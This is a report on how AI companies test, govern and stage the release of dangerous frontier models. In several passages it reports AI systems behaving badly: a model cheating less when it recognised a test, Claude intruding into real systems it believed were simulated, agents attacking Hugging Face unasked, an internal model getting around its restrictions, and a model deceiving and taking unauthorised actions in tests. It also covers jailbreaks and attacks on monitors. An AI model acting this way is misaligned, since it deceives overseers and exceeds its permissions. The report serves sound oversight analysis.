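Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue rewards, then gave it coding problems it could pass by cheating. When Anthropic described the exercise as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less and often reasoned that the test called for restraint. The description hardly changed the behaviour of the version without this training. A developer that saw only the results from the exercise described as a test would have overestimated the safety of the model trained to pursue rewards.

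The same problem arises with ordinary models. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests like the one that went wrong at AISI, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be more aware that they are being tested. Improved training would support a launch, but if the models are more aware of tests, the better results would be weak evidence of how they behave in real use.

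A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will always behave well when it believes it is being tested.

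Time also limits these estimates. Anthropic's review before its staff start using a new model is much shorter than the later ones and consists mostly of discussions. Most or all of the evidence comes from older checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved earlier in training. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should perhaps come at this point, since internal use may be the greater danger. For Model 2, Anthropic began with limited use in better-controlled settings, which reduced the risk while the company gathered more evidence.

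*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that short tests can miss behaviour that develops only over long tasks or repeated interactions. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch. Something that happens once in a million exchanges has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but would happen about 133 times in 133 million exchanges, the number in the contractor gap.

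Incidents can also be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four intrusions. The fourth dated from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, in a set that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about those transcripts, but the first search had also seemed thorough and still missed an intrusion.

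Companies also design, run and interpret their own tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depended on in-house methods or on settings unavailable to the public. It also found that this was common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and test material that had leaked into training.

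Outside review can expose weak reasoning even when the conclusion is right. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

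A review's value also depends on what the reviewers can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so they could check whether the argument was coherent but not whether the evidence was sound. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. For its November review of the section on automated research, METR had extensive non-public data as well.

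### The critique from safety engineering

Engineers have used safety cases for much longer than AI developers, beginning formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the method. An engineering safety case begins when development begins and continues until the system goes out of service. AI developers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to launch because tests found nothing wrong. The paper argues that nobody would accept this for an aircraft. Passengers can trust an engine because engineers reduced the danger at every stage of its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence.

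Their alternative starts by listing the events that could cause harm and follows each one through the life of the system. For biological weapons, a developer would record what it did about dangerous material in the training data, how much risk remained after safety training, and what the filters and later monitoring added. A hazard log would list each danger and the action it required. In the small safety case above, this would add claims about how the developer trained the model and will respond to problems after launch. A log that named someone responsible for the filters on every route might also have exposed the contractor gap sooner.

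Feakins and colleagues also object to AI safety cases that present evidence for a claim without explaining how the evidence supports it. One published example uses only test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. An engineer would expect an argument for why those results justify the claim, so that readers can challenge the reasoning as well as the data.

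Anthropic's August report partly answers the main criticism, since it includes claims about the training process and describes failures during training. In one failure, which the final test scores alone would not have shown, a bug taught an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to carry out bad behaviour that the data should only have taught it to report. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the error.

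The comparison with aviation is limited because aircraft engineers usually understand why a design choice makes an engine safer, while AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an engine. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work well for frontier AI, and they want industry standards to fill some of the gap.

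British safety law also requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this rule could help with AI, where even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to outweigh everything else. But if the harm is practically unlimited, hardly any cost is disproportionate, so the rule doesn't remove that difficulty. Somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and in established safety engineering that is the "risk owner", who must either accept the risk or spend more on reducing it.

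## Who takes the decision and who checks it

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has the main say over whether to accept the remaining risk, but the two companies check that decision in different ways. If staff discover two weeks before a launch that 2% of the model's traffic will never reach the filters, someone has to decide whether to fix the problem first, launch anyway or cancel the launch. In the invented example, that gap was enough to push expected deaths over the company's limit.

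### The decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff would record the gap in a Safeguards Report, which covers how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the group can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or a more limited launch.

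The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. This person can reject the group's advice and accept the risk, or decide without the group taking part. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", so it can delay a launch only as long as management is willing to wait.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Board can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI doesn't need the Board's approval before a launch, so the directors have to learn of a problem in time to use this power.

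OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, relies on the same decision procedure. It adds a useful requirement to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could foreseeably undermine that judgement. For example, if the written case for a launch assumed that the filters covered all traffic, staff would have to reopen it if a gap were discovered.

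### The decision at Anthropic

Anthropic organises its decisions around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than at each launch. Staff experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide whether the development and deployment plans can go ahead. The officer also approves relevant launches, and so would probably be the first to hear of the filter gap. Anthropic's policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

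After approving a report, they share it and their decisions with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. A decision to go ahead needs approval from the Board and the Trust only when the case for it relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The policy gives neither body explicit power to reverse other launch decisions, although a board can usually replace a chief executive.

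Anthropic also publishes separate analyses of some models launched between reports. It does so at release if a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish the analysis, by which time its staff may have been using the model for weeks.

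| Who | Can they delay a launch? | Can they veto it? | Who can overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Only while management waits | No | The chief executive |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Yes | The Board |
| OpenAI's Board | Yes | Yes, by reversing the decision | Nobody named in the framework |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, by withholding approval | Probably, in the same way | No rule for a disagreement with the chief executive |
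| Anthropic's chief executive | Yes | Yes | No rule for a disagreement with the officer |
| Anthropic's Board and Trust | Only where the policy requires their approval | Only where the policy requires their approval | Nobody named in the policy |

### Taking, overseeing and auditing risk

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups. Those who run the business take the risks and have to manage them. Separate risk staff set limits and challenge the business. Internal auditors, who answer to the board and not to management, check that everyone else does what they claim to do. The product team would build the filters, a risk officer would test the claim that they cover all traffic, and an auditor would later check whether the officer had tested it.

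OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serves as its risk staff, but the group's independence is weak. Management appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who objects too often could lose the seat. Outside auditors review OpenAI's security controls, and the company assesses its governance framework each year, with its legal department choosing what to consider. Neither is an independent audit of its launch decisions.

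Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a bank's chief risk officer, but also helps make launch decisions. The officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches, and so oversees decisions that he or she helped to make. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year. The review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved the right report without checking whether the filters worked.

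These gaps are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on how they identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

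AI risk management is young, which excuses some of the low scores, but not those on governance, because appointing a risk officer or an auditor requires no new science. The median governance score was only 20%, although a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75%. Anthropic was the only company to describe a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

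The researchers also found that most companies had almost no process for discovering risks that nobody had listed in advance. None scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" to describe important steps like a pause, and often left it unclear who held a veto.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a careless company with a good policy would outscore a careful one that writes little down. Their study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is more recent and covers safety practices more broadly, and it found some of the same gaps in governance.

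### Staff who notice a breach

An engineer might notice the unfiltered traffic before any committee does. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a Board member. Anthropic promises to investigate each complaint, protect whoever made it, and update the Board every quarter, including on unfounded complaints. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

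These channels work only if staff know what the company has claimed. An engineer who knows about an unfiltered route can't tell that a Risk Report is wrong without reading it. Anthropic shares lightly redacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, those staff were also entitled to the unredacted version. Because the company has grown and some of the information is sensitive, Anthropic now promises that version only to a group of at least 200 employees, which is still a lot of people who could object.

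Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a violation, and the company promises to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though access to very sensitive material is limited. The framework leaves the details of reporting to a separate policy and has no equivalent of Anthropic's quarterly updates to the Board.

### Outside review of risk reports

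Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so the requirement will probably apply to its next heavily redacted report.

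Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The timing is much weaker, because reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it, and within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days, so a reviewer might well spot the filter gap only after the launch. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the Board and the Trust consider the report.

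Even a late review can correct what the public has heard. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its August report, which METR read, Anthropic was less sure than in the public version that the research speed-up was below a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Someone with only the public version couldn't have known that anything was missing. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

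Reviews can also prompt changes. METR later published an updated review of the February report that accounted for revisions it expected Anthropic to make.

### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who sees only a report depends on what the company chose to include. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

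The case for embedded evaluators rests partly on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. With the filter gap, for example, an outsider could test the model for months without learning that some of its traffic bypassed the filter.

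Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun work under these terms and that the company was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The METR team's six members use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, although it could veto those from METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. It can still demand redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in each category.

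METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, began working at Anthropic on August 12. By October 29 they had held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even with this access, their estimate was uncertain. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

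METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a serious concern because a faster race could itself raise the risk. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

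Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors also keep much of what they see confidential, but they apply established rules and can legally enforce them, whereas METR has no such rules or powers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence itself should be public, not only an evaluator's verdict, because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If some of the evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator could examine the same material and publish a separate verdict, so that outsiders would at least learn whether the two agreed.

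A harsher critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Accountants would normally have to step aside from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people being audited.

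Money is less of a problem. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, although AI companies give it free access to their models. In August it announced funding commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, so it can afford to grow. But donations don't weaken social ties or stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

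OpenAI has allowed narrower access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring, with similar results. Engineers can act on such findings straight away, but each exercise covers one system for a few weeks. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires outside testing only when the company decides that a launch warrants it.

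Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators' findings don't influence decisions. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators can try to disprove. A good example is "Every request passes through the filters", which a single counterexample would refute. Apollo has a stake in this because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the proposal would make it much harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome finding.

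### Judging a launch with a stake in it

No outside evaluator can stop a launch at either company, and the executives who can stop one usually gain from going ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch would earn a company's owners $3 billion but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would wipe out the company, worth $500 billion, and cost everyone else $10 trillion. The owners' expected loss is $0.5 billion, which is less than they would earn from the launch, while the expected loss to everyone else is $10 billion. Even a rational executive who wanted to protect the company would therefore have too little reason to hold back.

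Pressure can also be indirect. Someone who has spent a year on a model, and whose reputation depends on it, may sincerely find the evidence for its safety more convincing than an outsider would.

Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom", but says Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". He argues that a company can build carefully and still succeed, which makes safety something that companies compete on. This competition rewards safety that customers can see more than it rewards precautions against a rare catastrophe, which customers can't easily compare. OpenAI relies more on procedure, with expert advice, published results and a Board that can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

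There is a reasonable case for letting insiders decide on a launch, but it better supports letting them argue for the launch than giving them the final say. Insiders know the model best, and an outsider who loses nothing from a delay may give too little weight to the medical research or other benefits it would hold up. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, but its policy has no such rule for the two people who approve its launches. Anthropic already has a procedure in which the Board and the Trust must both agree, and it could extend that procedure to any launch whose catastrophic risk it rates above "low".

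## Options between full release and no release

A company that thinks a model is too dangerous to release to everyone can still let some people use it, or let everyone use part of it. The options in the table differ in how many people can use the dangerous abilities and how easily the company can undo the release if it has made a mistake.

| Option | Risk it mainly lowers | Main cost | Where it fails |
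|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | The public gets few of the benefits | Theft, sabotage by the model, faster AI research |
| Access for selected defenders | Attacks on the software they maintain | Everyone else waits | Rivals catch up before defenders finish their repairs |
| Access for verified users | Misuse by anonymous customers | Honest applicants face checks and delays | Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders |
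| Release in stages | Harms that appear early and on a small scale | Delay | Harms that appear only at the last stage |
| Release with some abilities blocked | Misuse in the blocked fields | Filters stop harmless requests too | Jailbreaks |
| Full release with monitoring and a way to withdraw | Repeated or prolonged misuse | Less privacy, sudden interruptions | Harm that happens before anyone notices |

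### Internal use only

Keeping a model inside the company prevents malicious customers from using it, but theft and sabotage remain risks. Harm can also spread outside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and The Decoder reported that fending them off took real effort.

A company can reduce these risks by giving the model few permissions, recording what it does and starting with limited use, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Internal use mainly benefits the company, though, and outsiders get no chance to find problems that its tests missed. Cancelling a launch leaves the same risks in place if staff keep using the model.

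### GPT-2 and release in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, and published only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between stages, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and studied how convincing readers found the text. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

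OpenAI could stop after any stage, but it could not reverse a completed stage because it had put the weights online. It also lost control of the timetable in August 2019, when two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

The GPT-2 episode left some people suspicious of companies that call their own models too dangerous to release, since the claim is also good publicity. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Reddit commenters brought up GPT-2 and asked whether the new warnings were hype or marketing (InfoQ, 2026). However, outsiders could measure much of the danger from Mythos Preview.

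### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

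The second example worried Anthropic more. Finding a flaw helps a defender as much as an attacker, but an attacker also needs an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could build the pieces of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack, which was one of the main reasons for restricting it.

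The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check whether the model's reputation was inflated, and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

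### What the defenders did with the time

Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. The choice of partners makes sense because one repair to a widely used program protects millions of people who have never used the model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

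By May 22, Anthropic and its first partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports across all severities. These figures make repairs look somewhat slower than they were, since most of the reports were recent and some maintainers patch without announcing it. But attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found and not yet fixed, and even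 a finished patch protects only the people who install it.

A restricted release helps most when a partner can repair its own code quickly, as Mozilla could. It helps a small hospital less, because the hospital has to wait for its suppliers to make repairs. It also lets a private company decide whose software gets attention first.

### How long the head start lasted

Other companies' closed models caught up with Claude Mythos within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level and became the second model to complete the simulated network attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing centres, reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack by July. The testers had switched off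 safeguards that ordinary customers face, so the ability was widespread by then but mostly behind filters.

By late September, anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview. On September 29, Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, which required taking control of open-source programs, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which had replaced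 Mythos Preview in June.

So the defenders had a little under six months before attackers could get similar help without a company monitoring their use. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other developers would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and Z.AI had one in less than four. The next head start may help less, because the most dangerous models keep improving while defenders are still fixing the old flaws. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

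Nobody knows how many attacks the delay prevented. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the danger started to appear in October, when many critical flaws became public in a short time. Some people called this "Black October". He adds that the strain on the people who respond to such flaws looks like a sign that the system is working. Without the earlier repairs, attackers with GLM-5.3 would have had thousands more flaws to choose from, if they could find them.

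### Verified users

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced security tools, which is far more organisations than it can choose by hand. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply to use its models with fewer filters. In October 2026, the company expanded the programme to three levels of access so that teams can apply for the level that suits their work.

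Identity checks deter anonymous criminals but don't stop an employee who takes a bribe or a thief who takes over an approved account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year one approved organisation in a thousand lets an attacker in. With 200 organisations, that would happen about once every five years. With 200,000, it would happen 200 times a year, and the developer would need to monitor verified users almost as closely as it monitors the public.

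Developers can also tailor access to a user's field. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a model without its biology and chemistry filters but with its cyber filters still on. If someone stole a biologist's password, they could use the model's dangerous biology and chemistry abilities, but the cyber filters would still apply.

### Release with some abilities blocked

On June 9, Anthropic released a single model to everyone as Fable 5, with cyber filters, and to the Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, without those filters. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. The same happens when someone seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model. In early use, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch to the older model.

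Outsiders working for rewards spent over 1,000 hours attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer a whole class of harmful requests. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule such jailbreaks out, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch the people using them.

The filters also stop legitimate work, because an engineer looking for a flaw to fix sends much the same request as a criminal looking for one to exploit. Anthropic therefore blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that barely gets past the filters yields little of use to an attacker. At launch, it diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including those from people developing medicines.

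A company also has to be open about what it blocks. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Users who are told about a limit can go elsewhere. Secret limits also make outside tests of the model unreliable, because researchers can't tell whether an ability is blocked or missing.

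### Monitoring and withdrawal

Some attacks consist of many requests that each look innocent, so a filter that checks them one at a time will miss the pattern. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it can review past requests. This applies to business customers too, some of whom have good reasons not to want their data stored.

If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the company can switch the model off. A government order prompted the first big test of this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

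The shutdown was quick. The programmer Simon Willison was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute; the one at 6:57 pm Pacific time succeeded and the next one failed (Willison, 2026). A writer at the hardware site ServeTheHome had a development project "stopped in its tracks". Defenders also lost Mythos 5, and some American organisations regained access only after the government approved it on June 26. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming more often.

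Anthropic later found that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. On that evidence, the bypass added very little risk, and the two-and-a-half-week suspension was not worthwhile. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The government might have reacted differently if such a scale had existed in June.

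Withdrawal also can't undo harm. An exploit that someone obtained on June 11 would still have worked on June 13.

### Why published weights close off these options

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to apply filters, ban users, monitor use or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which can be removed from GLM-5.3 for about $1,200, according to Vonk. The developer also can't restrict the model to verified users, since any of them could pass on a copy.

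A developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users of its service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American government testers examined the model in the meantime. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers published these results on July 23, four days before the deadline, which left Moonshot little time to respond. A few months of hosted use would have given outsiders time to find problems while Moonshot could still withdraw the model.

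Openness has advantages for defenders. Nobody can take away a model that runs on the user's own machine, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access to it in June. Hugging Face also used open-weight models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. These are good reasons to publish most models, but if a model can build exploits as well as Mythos Preview, the case for waiting until people have installed the most important patches is stronger.

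### The case for learning by doing

A cautious developer misses much of what it could learn from seeing people use and attack its safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a related argument about companies' safety policies. He argues that mature methods for managing the dangers of AI could take decades to develop because the dangers are so varied and poorly understood. He therefore wants companies to publish imperfect policies early, try them and fix what goes wrong, much as software companies improve their products. He would judge a company partly by how often it revises its policy and whether it resolves the questions it left open.

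Karnofsky considers delaying either AI development or regulation until risk management is mature, and finds both options unappealing because the wait could be so long. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The argument for acting first and correcting mistakes later is strong for policies, because a company can rewrite a bad policy the next month. Applying it to the models themselves is riskier, although Fable 5 offers some support. Researchers found a weakness within days of the launch, and Anthropic had a fix in under three weeks.

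Some mistakes can't be corrected after a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten releases has an independent 10% chance of going wrong. The company can expect about one failure, and if it resembles the Fable 5 bypass, the company will learn from it. But if a failure means an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, the chance of getting through all ten releases safely is only 35%, and the company would learn from a failure too late to prevent the catastrophe. Karnofsky concedes that firm answers about some dangers may not be possible until systems that clearly pose them exist.

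Developers can still test safeguards first on a model whose mistakes would do less harm. In April, Anthropic planned to try its new cyber safeguards on an Opus model less dangerous than Mythos Preview before releasing anything as capable as Mythos Preview to the public. Developers can learn from such a trial that a filter misses some traffic or blocks too many chemists, but not how a more capable model will behave, so the first use of a new dangerous ability is always partly an experiment. That experiment is safest with few users, weights that stay on the company's servers, and a shutdown procedure that staff have already rehearsed.

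## Launches delayed or cancelled and training paused

In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a model shortly before its launch, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. A case from 2022 is a useful comparison because enough time has passed to see what happened afterwards.

| Company and date | What it held back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2022 | The first version of Claude | Worry about speeding up AI progress | About a year |
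| OpenAI, August 2026 | Training of its newest models, and some work on Astra | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra could carry out very dangerous cyberattacks | Two weeks, but longer for the largest training run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model got around its restrictions | Began after September 20 |
| OpenAI, September 28, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Permanent, with a successor in mid-November |
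| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next model | A stricter internal standard | At least six weeks |

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company explained that it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI abilities. It worried more about pushing other companies to move faster by showing off the model than about the model hurting someone.

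OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's decision to release Claude therefore depended on what other companies did. Keeping Claude private had little further effect once ChatGPT had shown what a chatbot could do.

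The delay probably postponed the chatbot race by several months at most. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be the company that most people first associated with AI. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of that chance, since Claude might not have caught on as ChatGPT did. Anthropic explained the decision publicly only after the delay had ended, so publicity was probably not a motive.

### OpenAI's August pause

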